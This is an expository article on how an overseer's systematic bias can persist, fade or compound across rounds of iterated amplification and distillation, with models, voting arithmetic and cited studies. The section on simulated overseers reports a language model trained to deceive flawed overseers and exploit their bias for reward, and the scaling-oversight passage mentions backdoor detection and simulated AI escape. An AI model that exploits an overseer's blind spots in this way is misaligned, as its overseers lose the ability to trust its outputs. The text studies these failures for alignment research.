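# Compounding of systematic bias across rounds of iterated amplification and distillation

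## How iterated amplification works, and what it means for a bias to compound

Iterated amplification trains a machine-learning model to answer questions too hard for a person to answer or check alone. A person works on each question with several copies of the current model, the model learns to reproduce the team's answers by itself, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei set out the method at OpenAI in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). It is also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a name that comes from Ajeya Cotra's guest post *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*.

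Each version of the model helps produce the training data for its successor, so an early mistake can reach every later version. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposes a closely related method, leaves open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next or whether training can dampen them. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) calls it a crucial assumption of IDA that errors do not keep accumulating over the iterations. The problem is most serious for a systematic bias, which is an error in the same direction in case after case. Such a bias may fade over the rounds, stay the same size, or compound, which means that it grows from round to round.

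The idea behind iterated amplification is still in use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes "amplified oversight" in its plan for training aligned models. It proposes to reduce any question that is too hard to supervise directly to questions that people are assumed to be able to supervise.

### One round of the loop

Training needs a signal that separates good answers from bad ones. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph, but neither method works for designing a city's transit system. Waiting to see how the system performs would delay each new data point by ten years, in the example Christiano and colleagues give. They propose delegation, because a person who cannot solve the whole problem may still be able to split it into parts and combine the answers.

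In their notation H is the human expert and X is the model in training. H is the overseer, the one whose judgments supply the training signal. Amplify^H(X), the amplified overseer, is H together with several copies of X. One round goes as follows:

1. The system draws a question Q from a chosen distribution of questions.
2. H thinks of a subquestion that would help with Q, and a copy of X answers it. H reads the answer and poses the next subquestion, up to a preset number.
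3. H combines the subanswers into an answer A to the original question.
4. X trains on the pair (Q, A), and so learns to produce A from Q directly, with no H and no splitting.

Steps 2 and 3 are amplification. Step 4 is distillation, the training of a single fast model to reproduce what a slower system does.

Suppose Q is the question of which of two transit designs is better. H might ask how useful each design would be, what it would cost and what could go wrong with it, then weigh the answers. The cost question splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Each round involves only one level of splitting, but the depth builds up because X has already learned to answer the smaller questions. At first X answers at random, so H is effectively alone. X then learns to answer the questions H can answer alone, and after that the ones H can answer with that much help.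 If all goes well, X's answers eventually approximate those of what Christiano and colleagues call "an exponentially large team of copies of H".

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) says that with unlimited data, model size and training time, the process would reach a fixed point, at which another round changes nothing. This fixed point amounts to an enormous tree of humans who consult one another, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger argues that whether the result is aligned with human interests depends heavily on which humans are in the tree and what policy they follow. Bias depends on the same things, because a flaw in how H splits or weighs questions would be present at every node.

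Describing iterated amplification in rounds simplifies the 2018 procedure, in which question-answering and training ran in parallel and the training targets for X changed as X improved. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a version with discrete steps. System X_k answers the subquestions, the user combines those answers into a guess Â, and the stronger system X_(k+1) trains on Q as if Â were the correct answer.

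### The human predictor and the missing objective

Consulting H for every training example would take too much of H's time, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model, the human predictor H', to imitate H. They record H's decisions on a sample of questions, and H' learns to predict which subquestions H will pose and which final answer H will give. H' then takes H's place, and X learns from Amplify^H'(X). Splitting questions and combining subanswers are much simpler to learn than the whole task. In their experiments, H' needed tens of thousands of examples, while direct supervised learning of the full tasks needed tens of millions. They have to keep updating H' because the subanswers that H responds to change as X improves.

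Replacing H with H' spreads H's biases, because H' learns H's habits along with H's skill and applies both to every training question, including those H never saw. Where H' predicts H badly, it also adds its own errors.

Some game-playing systems use a closely related loop. AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself, improves on its current network by searching through possible moves, trains the network to imitate the outcome of the search, and repeats. The key difference, according to Christiano and colleagues, is that a game has an external objective, because the rules determine who won, while iterated amplification has none. Instead, H implicitly defines a good answer by how it combines the subanswers, which usually involves value judgments as well as facts. X is meant to learn this goal along with the skill.

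Nothing in the loop flags an error that H and X share. If H always underrates maintenance costs, then so does Amplify^H(X). X's training loss measures only how far X is from its target, so the loss goes down as X acquires the same bias. In the 2018 system, H returned a question mark whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. This catches copies of X that contradict each other, but it misses a bias they share because their answers agree.

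### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles with exact answers. X had to apply a permutation many times over, evaluate a variable from a chain of definitions, sum a function over all inputs that match a pattern, measure the distance between two points in a directed graph, and find the root of the tree that contains a given point. On all five, X did about as well as a model trained on the true answers, with at worst a modest slowdown and roughly twice the computation per question. Calls to H ranged from 6,000 for the chains of definitions to 24,000 for the graph distances.

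In all of these runs, H was code. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), explains that the team had not yet used an actual human, who would have introduced complications. The code split every question by a sound rule, so the overseer was unbiased. For "primitive questions", such as where the permutation sends a single item, H received the correct answer directly, without going through X. Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of depth, because a deeper question needs several correct subanswers at once. The experiments show that the procedure can be stable without an external objective, but they do not test what happens to an overseer's bias, because no run used a biased H.

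A small change to the permutation puzzle, which Christiano and colleagues did not try, suggests what such a test might find. The task is to find where an item lands after a given number of applications of the permutation. For an odd number such as 11, H asks X for 5 applications, asks for 5 more from there, and finishes with a single application. Suppose H always forgets the final application. For 5 applications, H then delivers 2 plus 2, or 4, and X learns to do the same. For 11, H delivers 4 plus 4, or 8. For 23 it delivers 16, and for 47 it delivers 32. The shortfalls are 1, 3, 7 and 15, each one more than twice the previous one. X could still predict its training targets perfectly, so only a comparison with the true answers would expose the fault. The researchers had those answers because they had chosen puzzles that a computer can solve outright.

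### Random error, systematic bias and where a bias comes from

Asking more copies of X reduces the part of the error that differs between the copies but leaves the part they have in common. Repeated weighing on a kitchen scale works the same way. If the readings vary by ten grams or so from one weighing to the next, that is random error, and averaging reduces it. The typical error of an average of n independent readings is the error of one reading divided by the square root of n, so 100 weighings reduce ten grams to one. If the owner also forgot to zero the scale, so that every reading is 50 grams too high, that is systematic bias, and averaging more readings doesn't reduce it.

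Human judgment has offsets of this sort too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tasks "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". It argues that an AI agent trained on flawed judgments will make mistakes, and that these will concentrate where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, because training for approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice.

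Bowkis and colleagues grant that repeated effort usually corrects errors of judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to abandon it. But that correction came from testing ideas against the world, and the paper notes that this works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. The paper is about using AI agents for safety research, and it supports its case with argument rather than measurement. The argument applies to iterated amplification to the extent that the loop repeats its judgments without testing them.

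Bias can come from the overseer, who chooses the subquestions and weighs the answers, and from the learner's prior, meaning what a model favours before it sees any data. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes IDA as if only the overseer mattered. It bases the stronger AI's alignment on the claim that all its capabilities and behaviour originate from human supervision. That could be strictly true only in Hubinger's limiting case, with infinite data and a perfect imitator. Real training data leave gaps, which the prior fills. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* warns that an agent whose inductive biases differ from ours may find solutions that people neither expect nor want, and suggests that more labelled data alone may not fix this.

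Christiano and colleagues expect that X may solve a task in a totally different way from H's decomposition. They regard this as a strength, since treating a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving its pieces. But it also means that X can match H on the training questions and depart from H elsewhere, in a direction that H never chose. Such departures can draw a whole chain of learners towards the prior.

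### A simple model of compounding

A little arithmetic helps to keep the possible outcomes apart. The following model is an expository device, not a published result about iterated amplification. Let b(t) be the size of the bias after t rounds, and suppose that

b(t+1) = g·b(t) + c.

The gain, g, is the factor by which one round multiplies the bias it receives. The constant c is the new bias that each round adds, regardless of how much it receives. An overseer with a fixed habit contributes to c in every round, and a learner's prior can do the same. If their biases are in opposite directions, c is the net effect. In the permutation example, the forgetful H has g = 2 because it uses X's faulty answer twice, and c = 1 because it forgets one more step each round.

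With no bias at the start and c = 1, the model gives these values:

| Gain g | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 8.8 | settles at 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | grows by 1 each round |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | about 57 | grows ever faster |

If the gain g is below 1, the bias settles at c/(1 − g), where c is the bias each round adds. At that level, each round removes as much bias as it adds. With g = 0.9 the bias settles at ten times c, so a loop that dampens errors can still end up with a large one. Halving c halves every figure in the table but doesn't change which rows settle, because that depends only on the gain.

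If c is zero and the loop only inherits a bias at the start, the bias fades when g is below 1, stays constant when g equals 1 and grows when g is above 1. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, use matching terms (decay, maintenance and amplification) for traits they planted in language models and tracked through repeated training on the models' own output. They count a run as amplification if, at the fourth cycle or later, the trait scores at least 15 points higher than in the seed model on a 100-point scale. In most of their supervised runs the trait faded or held steady, which would correspond to a g of 1 or less. But their loops have no overseer who splits questions and recombines answers, so the result does not give a value of g for iterated amplification.

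The model treats a bias as one number and keeps g and c fixed, although both could vary with the kind of question and the stage of training. It also ignores the ceiling that many biases have. A system that prefers one answer in 95 per cent of cases has little room left, so growth at a gain above 1 must eventually flatten out. The gain is also hard to estimate from the early rounds. After three rounds the bias is 2.7 for g = 0.9 and 3.3 for g = 1.1, a difference that ordinary measurement noise could hide, even though in the model the bias settles only for g = 0.9.

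## What the amplification step does to an overseer's errors

Amplification lets H answer harder questions by combining many answers from X, but any of those answers could be wrong. Christiano worked through the consequences in 2016. Suppose a combined answer rests on ten decisions, each decision independently fails 1 per cent of the time, and a single failure ruins the result. The probability that all ten succeed is 0.99^10, or about 0.904, so the combined answer fails almost 10 per cent of the time.

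If X learns to reproduce these combined answers, including the failures, and the next combination is built from ten of them, that combination fails 63 per cent of the time. One more round raises this to 99.996 per cent. As long as failures are rare, each round multiplies their rate by about ten, the number of decisions that must all go right. Christiano concluded that repetition could quickly drive the failure probability towards 1, even if it starts very small.

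In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) made a similar calculation for a chain in which each trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. The chain succeeds only if oversight succeeds at every level. For a final model 400 Elo points above the first overseer, they estimated success rates of 13.5 per cent in the deception game Mafia, 51.7 per cent in debate (where a judge who guesses scores 50 per cent), 10.0 per cent in finding backdoors in code and 9.4 per cent in a simulated AI escape.

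### Voting among copies

Christiano's remedy, reliability amplification, uses redundancy. The system draws three copies of the agent, which discuss the decision and each propose an action. Each copy then approves or rejects every proposal, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

Let ε be the chance that a copy is bad. The chance of two or more bad copies is about 3ε², which is negligible when ε is small. The chance of exactly one bad copy is about 3ε. If the group chose among the three proposals at random, it would pick the bad one a third of the time, and the failure rate would be ε, the same as with one copy. The scheme therefore improves on one copy only if the two good copies recognise good proposals more often than chance. If they always do, the group fails only when two or three copies are bad, and the failure rate drops from ε to the order of ε².

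If three independent copies each err with probability p, their majority vote errs with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is the sum of 3p²(1 − p) for exactly two errors and p³ for three. With p = 0.01, the vote errs about 3 times in 10,000.

That can offset the multiplication of failures. If H takes such a vote on each of the ten decisions, a failure rate of 1 per cent falls to 0.3 per cent after one round and 0.03 per cent after two. But a failure rate of 5 per cent rises to 7 per cent after one round, 13 per cent after two and 39 per cent after three. In this example, the loop becomes more reliable with every round if the initial failure rate is below about 3.5 per cent, and less reliable if it is higher.

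Voting also has a cost, because copies that argue and judge have less time to think about the decision itself. Christiano stated a condition for reliability and capability to rise together. Suppose that one voting step divides the failure rate by R and costs Δ units of capability, while one step of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and gains Δ′ units. Undoing the damage of one capability step takes log R′ / log R voting steps, so the loop comes out ahead if

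Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, if R = 100 and R′ = 10, one voting step makes up for two capability steps. The condition then holds if two capability steps add more capability than one voting step removes. Christiano thought the condition plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

He also saw cases where voting could not work. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random. The copies will rarely agree, and if they can't recognise each other's answers as good, the failure rate can't fall below 1 per cent. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the other two could also sway the vote.

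Voting can make very long chains of steps reliable when each step has a single right answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves. Each model call handled one move, and the system kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If each sample is right with probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). For p = 0.99 and k = 4, the wrong answer wins about once in 100 million steps.

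The researchers split the problem into moves themselves, so this system, like the coded overseer of 2018, had no biased judgment about how to divide it. The method also requires the right answer to be at least as likely as any wrong one at every step. A systematic bias can break that requirement on the questions it affects. With p = 0.4 and k = 4, the right answer wins only 16 per cent of the time, so the vote does worse than a single sample.

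### When the usual answer is wrong

The effect of a majority vote reverses at an error rate of one half:

| Chance that one copy errs | Majority of 3 errs | Majority of 101 errs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | practically never |
| 0.2 | 0.104 | practically never |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | about 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | about 0.98 |

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of samples grows, the chance that the right answer gets more votes than a wrong one approaches 1 if the right answer is more likely to be sampled, and 0 if the wrong answer is.

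A reader commented on Christiano's proposal that if the agent is very likely to fail on some questions, voting makes failure on those questions even more likely. Christiano's set-up excluded such questions by definition, because it treated the agent as a random draw between a policy that behaves well on every input, with probability 1 − ε, and a bad policy, with probability ε. An overseer with a systematic bias is instead a single policy that behaves well on most inputs and badly on certain kinds.

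The reversal compounds over repeated rounds. Suppose H settles each question by a three-way vote, and X then learns to give each answer as often as the vote does. If X starts out wrong 60 per cent of the time on some question, the next five rounds take it to 65, 72, 80, 90 and 97 per cent. If it starts out wrong 40 per cent of the time on another, they take it to 35, 28, 20, 10 and 3 per cent. Near one half, each round multiplies the distance from one half by about 1.5. The average error over the two questions stays at 50 per cent throughout, so someone who tracked only that average might conclude that nothing was happening. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that distillation copies the vote's frequencies exactly.

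*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports a similar split between questions, hidden by the average, though without any retraining. It compared single answers with majority votes over 64 samples on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama, because large gains on a few questions outweighed smaller losses on many. Agreement among the samples was a poor guide to which votes to trust. On the questions where Llama's samples agreed most, the winning answer was right only 28.6 per cent of the time.

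Both models are small and the questions were well beyond them, so a stronger model would probably lose on fewer questions. But iterated amplification is supposed to keep moving to questions the current model can't yet answer alone, where its most common answer is most likely to be wrong.

### Errors that copies share

The formula for three voters assumes that they err independently. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of error on every question, a majority vote among three of its answers reduces the error rate to 2.8 per cent. If the model instead errs on every question about maintenance costs and on no others, and these make up one question in ten, the error rate after the vote is still 10 per cent.

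Most real cases lie between these two. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models that act as judges make the same mistakes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges built from open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. Adding more judges of the same sort would help little, because the formula never rises above 1/ρ, or about 4.8 in this case. If the copies share a bias completely, ρ is 1 and any number of them is worth one.

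Better models were not more independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and each judged 91 to 93 per cent of the cases correctly, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in a larger set of models, with errors coinciding more often among the more accurate ones. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance.

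These studies mostly compare different models, whereas iterated amplification uses copies of a single model. The closest comparison in Hossain and colleagues is between two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different random seeds. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A mixture of strong and weak models gave more independent information than strong models alone, but on one of the two test sets its majority vote was 91.5 per cent accurate, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models.

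A majority vote can miss the right answer even when at least one voter gives it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions in a legal benchmark, but their majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5.

Christiano's copies talk before they vote, which might allow a copy that has noticed a flaw to persuade the others. In the model in *Debate or Vote* (2025), agents revise their beliefs in response to their peers' answers, but their expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round. The gains come almost entirely from the vote. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) extends the model by letting each agent form its own critique of the discussion. If these critiques favour the correct answer on average, belief in it rises. By the same reasoning, critiques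 that share a bias would push the group towards a wrong answer.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports that debating models quickly settled on a shared decision with a systematic bias in tasks that included judging chatbot answers and recommending investments. The effect was strongest at low sampling temperatures, where the models' answers varied least.

### Splitting questions to avoid the failure

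Christiano treats consistent failure as a separate problem, security amplification. In *universality and security amplification*, he imagines a clever argument that would convince any copy of him to sabotage the group. Ten copies that read it would all become saboteurs, so putting the same question to more copies wouldn't help. He proposes splitting the question into pieces so small that no copy ever sees the whole argument.

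The proposal needs a measure of how complex a question is. Christiano imagines a well-meaning person who makes up questions at random, and he defines the complexity of a question Q as −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that this person comes up with Q. Everyday questions therefore have low complexity, and long, contrived ones have high complexity. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest question that makes a single person behave badly.
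2. Let k_0 be the complexity of the basic questions, which nobody can split any further.
3. If k_0 is below k_A, the basic questions are safe, and a group can break a dangerous question into safe pieces.
4. The simplest successful attack on the group is then more complex than k_A. A group made of such groups is harder still to attack.

A subquestion is simpler than the question it came from if many different questions could have led to it. "When did this happen?" might come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu, so it reveals little about the original question.

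Testing can partly settle whether k_0 is below k_A. Christiano estimates that ten people searching for attacks could generate about 2 million random questions a year. He would feel fairly safe relying on 100 million random questions to contain no attacks, but quite unsafe relying on the same for 10^30.

Splitting also loses some skills. A translator who never sees the whole sentence will translate it worse, and after enough splitting the system may not know the language at all and have to consult a dictionary. In a note added to his first account of the problem, Christiano wrote that meta-execution, his procedure for splitting questions, cannot work on its own.

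The argument helps with an overseer's bias if the bias needs a complicated trigger. A reviewer who is too lenient towards a famous architect's design can judge its drainage fairly if the question about drainage doesn't name the architect. But an overseer who underrates maintenance costs will also underrate them when asked only "What will maintenance cost?" That question is already close to basic, so k_A is no higher than k_0 and step 3 fails. Further splitting then carries the bias to the bottom of the tree, and the bias affects every answer that uses a maintenance estimate.

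### Simulated overseers in a word game

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* gave overseers specific flaws and tested which forms of AI assistance compensated for them in a simplified version of the party game CodeNames. A language model, Llama 2 7B, saw six good words and four bad ones and gave a one-word clue. A fixed program then guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped at the first bad word. The true score was the number of good words guessed before that.

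The language model trained by reinforcement learning on a reward from an overseer, which was also a program. The experimenters gave it one of three flaws:

- The lazy overseer ignored two of the six good words, so it sometimes scored a clue too low.
- The negligent overseer ignored two of the four bad words, so it sometimes scored a clue too high.
- The biased overseer looked at every word but halved the similarity between the clue and two of the bad words, which also led to scores that were too high.

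In the base protocol, the overseer worked out the score alone. In consultancy, the model listed the good words that its clue targeted, and the overseer judged whether the program would guess them all. This compensates for laziness, because the overseer no longer has to go through the good words. In the critiques protocol, a second model pointed to bad words that the program might guess before a target, and the overseer only had to check these claims. This also compensates for negligence, because the overseer no longer has to go through the bad words. But it still has to compare a bad word with a target, and the biased overseer makes its errors in that comparison.

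The table below shows the results without any extra incentive to deceive. The last column is the score a flawless overseer would have given the same clues.

| Protocol | Overseer | True score | Overseer's score | Score without flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No flaws | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Base | Lazy | 3.06 | 2.40 | 3.06 |
| Base | Negligent | 2.78 | 4.22 | 2.78 |
| Base | Biased | 2.69 | 4.26 | 2.69 |
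| Consultancy | No flaws or lazy | 3.11 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.10 | 0.83 |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 | 2.14 | 0.88 |
| Critiques | No flaws, lazy or negligent | 2.95 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 | 1.90 | 0.22 |

In consultancy and critiques, the overseer's score is the number of targets if it accepts the clue and zero otherwise. This scale gives lower values than the true score, so the fair comparison is with the last column. Under critiques, even the overseer without flaws scored clues 0.54 too high, because the critic missed some of the bad words. The biased overseer scored them 1.68 too high.

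The code determines which protocol covers which flaw, as the experimenters acknowledge. In consultancy, the lazy overseer never reaches the step it would skip, so its training run is identical to the flawless overseer's. The experiment's contribution is to measure how much damage a flaw does when the protocol does not cover it. Each run trained one model under an overseer whose flaw stayed fixed, and the trained model never helped to oversee a successor. The experiment therefore gives evidence about c, the bias that a round adds, but not about the gain.

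The experimenters also ran versions that rewarded the model for deceiving the overseer. With the biased overseer, the true score fell from 2.69 to 1.46 in the base protocol, but only from 2.76 to 2.38 in consultancy and from 2.60 to 2.40 with critiques. Assistance seemed to limit the damage even where it didn't correct the bias. That protection disappeared when the experimenters replaced the language model with a search that sampled possible clues and kept the one with the highest reward. The true score then fell to between 1.13 and 1.16 in all three protocols. The language model may have exploited the bias less thoroughly than the search did, and the experimenters suspect that longer training would have had a larger effect.

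They suggest that several overseers could help if their biases differ. If people share a bias, the protocol would have to reward the model for correcting it, which they say "seems like a tall order".

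## What one round of distillation does to a bias

Distillation rarely produces an exact copy of the amplified overseer. The distilled model can lose some of the overseer's errors, keep others and exaggerate a few, depending largely on whether each error is random or systematic.

### Noisy labels and skewed labels

Suppose the amplified overseer estimates the yearly maintenance cost of many transit designs, and X trains on these estimates. The label for design x is

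y = f(x) + b(x) + e,

where f(x) is the true cost, b(x) is the overseer's systematic bias on designs like x, and e is random error that averages to zero. If X trains to minimise the squared difference between its own estimate m(x) and the label, its expected loss on x is

(m(x) − f(x) − b(x))² + Var(e).

The variance of the random error e does not depend on what X predicts, so X's best prediction is m(x) = f(x) + b(x), which includes all of the bias b(x) and none of the random error. If the overseer's estimates scatter widely around a level 20 per cent below the true cost, a well-trained X gives steady estimates that are 20 per cent too low.

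X may see each design only once, so the averaging has to happen across designs. A thousand designs share a pattern linking track length to cost, and the random errors pull X's estimate of that pattern in opposite directions. This works less well if X can memorise individual labels. A large model trained for many passes on a small set of examples may reproduce their random errors too.

With discrete answers, X can be right even when the amplified overseer is usually wrong. Suppose the overseer is right only 40 per cent of the time on some kind of question, and its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. Each wrong answer then appears 6 per cent of the time, so an X that gives the most likely answer is always right. If the overseer instead gives the same wrong answer every time it fails, that answer appears 60 per cent of the time and X is always wrong.

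In one image experiment, random label errors lost much of their effect when a network could also learn from cleaner labels. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, coloured handwritten digits red or green at random and trained networks to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They randomly flipped 5 per cent of the training labels for red digits and 25 per cent for green ones. When they trained a separate network for each colour, the green one did noticeably worse. A single network trained on both colours made about as many errors on green digits as on red ones, because it could apply what it had learned from the red labels to the green digits. If the experimenters had instead labelled every green 4 as belonging to 5–9, a network that sees colour could have learned the mistake as a rule about green fours.

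### The Farlamp project

With funding from Christiano, Richard Möhn looked for the same effect in the 2018 system itself. His question, stated in *Announcing the Farlamp project*, was when amplification raises or lowers the failure rate, and whether the loop always needs an explicit step to restore reliability, such as Christiano's voting scheme.

Möhn added overseer failures to the published code. In his first experiments, X learned to be more reliable than Amplify^H'(X), the amplified overseer that produced its training answers. Averaging over noisy labels would have this effect. If the result held at scale, each distillation step would correct some of the errors from combining many fallible answers, and the loop would need less voting.

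This evidence is weak, however. Möhn used a tiny model, little data and easy tasks so that he could run everything on his own machine, and he wrote that the experiments yielded few insights. Apart from the gain in reliability, the results either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of his own mistakes. He planned a paper and a version with reinforcement learning, but he left AI alignment research in 2020 while the paper was still being planned. He reports no test of systematic bias in his published summary.

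### How a model can exceed the skew of its data

So far X has at worst reproduced the overseer's bias, but it can also end up more biased than its training data. Suppose the amplified overseer answers a certain kind of question with A in 60 per cent of the examples and B in 40 per cent, and nothing in the questions separates the A cases from the B cases. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers and language models, penalises X for giving a low probability to the label in the training example. X minimises this loss by assigning A a probability of 60 per cent. A model whose probabilities match the actual frequencies in this way is calibrated.

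The skew of X's answers then depends on how the system turns probabilities into answers. X outputs A 60 per cent of the time if the system samples, but every time if the system picks the most likely label, as a majority vote among a very large number of copies would. Language models often sample at a temperature T, a setting that raises the odds to the power 1/T. Odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of A become 2.25 to 1 at T = 0.5, so the share of A rises to 69 per cent. At T = 0.1 it is 98 per cent.

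Developers have a good reason to pick the most likely label. The overseer answers A on 60 per cent of these questions and B on the rest, so always answering A agrees with the overseer 60 per cent of the time, whereas sampling agrees 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 per cent, of the time. Each answer of A is reasonable on its own, and the excess appears only in the total. But if developers train a successor on those answers, its training data will contain no B answers to these questions.

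Most questions contain some evidence. Suppose each one comes with a numerical clue that tends to be higher when the overseer chooses A. The clue's values form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for the A cases and one for the B cases. A still makes up 60 per cent of the labels. The table shows how often an ideal model outputs A, and its first column gives the accuracy the clue would allow if A and B were equally common. The figures are calculated, not measured.

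| Accuracy from the clue | Share of A when sampling | Share of A when picking the likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60% | 60% |
| 84% | 60% | 62% |
| 69% | 60% | 68% |
| 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 55% | 60% | 95% |
| 50% (no information) | 60% | 100% |

The skew hardly grows when the evidence is good. Poor evidence is seldom strong enough to outweigh the advantage A has from being more common. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) makes the general point that a classifier with the lowest possible error rate can still predict one label nearly always if the data separate the classes poorly, even when the labels are only slightly skewed. X may often have only weak evidence on the harder questions of later rounds.

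### Measuring bias amplification

*Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, defines bias amplification as the difference between the bias a trained model shows and the bias in its training data, so a model that exactly reproduces a strong skew has zero bias amplification.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured it for gender in image recognition. Their bias score for an output o and a group g is

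b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′),

where c counts how often o and g occur together and the sum runs over all groups. For cooking and women, this is the number of cooking images that show a woman, divided by the number that show a woman or a man. The researchers computed the score in the training data and again in the model's predictions on new images. They then averaged the increase over all outputs, each time for the group that the output already favoured in the training data.

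One dataset had about 60,000 photographs of 212 activities. The model scored combinations of an activity and the people and objects involved, and output the highest-scoring one. Men made up 33 per cent of the cooks in the training data but only 16 per cent in the predictions, so the gap from an even split doubled from 17 to 34 percentage points.

Cooking was an extreme case. The average increase was 5.0 percentage points, and only 46 per cent of the activities showed any amplification. For activities with a training score above 0.7, the average was 7.2 points. In a second dataset, with 66 types of object, about two-thirds of the objects showed amplification. The average increase there was 3.6 points according to the paper's text but 3.2 according to its results table.

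To reduce amplification, Zhao and colleagues also adjusted the predictions to bring each gender ratio within 0.05 of its training value. On the test images, amplification fell from 4.2 to 2.5 points for activities and from 4.0 to 2.1 for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. Because the adjustment uses the training data as its standard, in iterated amplification it could stop X from exceeding the overseer's bias but would not reduce that bias.

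Even if distillation increases a bias only modestly, that could decide whether the bias settles or grows over repeated rounds. If amplification multiplies a bias by a, and distillation then multiplies the result by d, the round's gain is a·d. With a = 0.9, the bias would settle if d = 1, but if d = 1.2, the gain is 1.08 and the bias grows.

### When amplification appears

Zhao and colleagues measured existing photographs, whereas Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, introduced a bias they could vary. In standard image datasets, they labelled a random half of the classes positive and the rest negative, and inverted the colours of positive images at a rate of ½ − ε and of negative images at ½ + ε. Inversion carries no information about the label at ε = 0 and reveals it completely at ε = ½.

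The measure compares, for each group and each label, how often the model predicts the label with how often the label occurs. A difference is positive if it extends the existing skew and negative if it reduces it, and the score is the average of these differences. For example, at ε = 0.3 and with equal numbers of positive and negative images, 80 per cent of the inverted images are negative and 80 per cent of the others are positive. A model that labels 88 per cent of the inverted images negative and 88 per cent of the others positive scores 0.08.

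The models did not amplify bias at ε = 0, where there was none to amplify. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, they did not amplify it at ε = ½ either, because the bias was already at its maximum. In between, the models consistently amplified the bias. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of objects and animals, the amplification score at ε = ½ was negative. Hall and colleagues suspect this was because the model sometimes failed to detect inverted images.

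The clearest pattern was that models amplified the bias more when the group was easier to recognise than the label. Early in training, they relied on inversion, which is easy to see, and amplified the bias strongly. Amplification declined as they learned to recognise the objects, then rose slightly near the end. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that models predicted inversion and the objects defined the groups, the early models dampened the bias. Another test blended two photographs, with one determining the label and the other the group. Models dampened the bias when the group image was faint and amplified it when the group image dominated.

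Bias amplification was lowest at an intermediate model size and rose for both smaller and larger models. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small model has to rely on easy features, while a large one can also use group membership as evidence for its answer. Beyond a certain amount, more training data reduced amplification. Amplification was also lower with very little data, perhaps because the models then failed to learn the bias. The regularisation setting that gave the best accuracy was weaker than the one that gave the least amplification, so a developer who tunes for accuracy alone may accept more bias than necessary.

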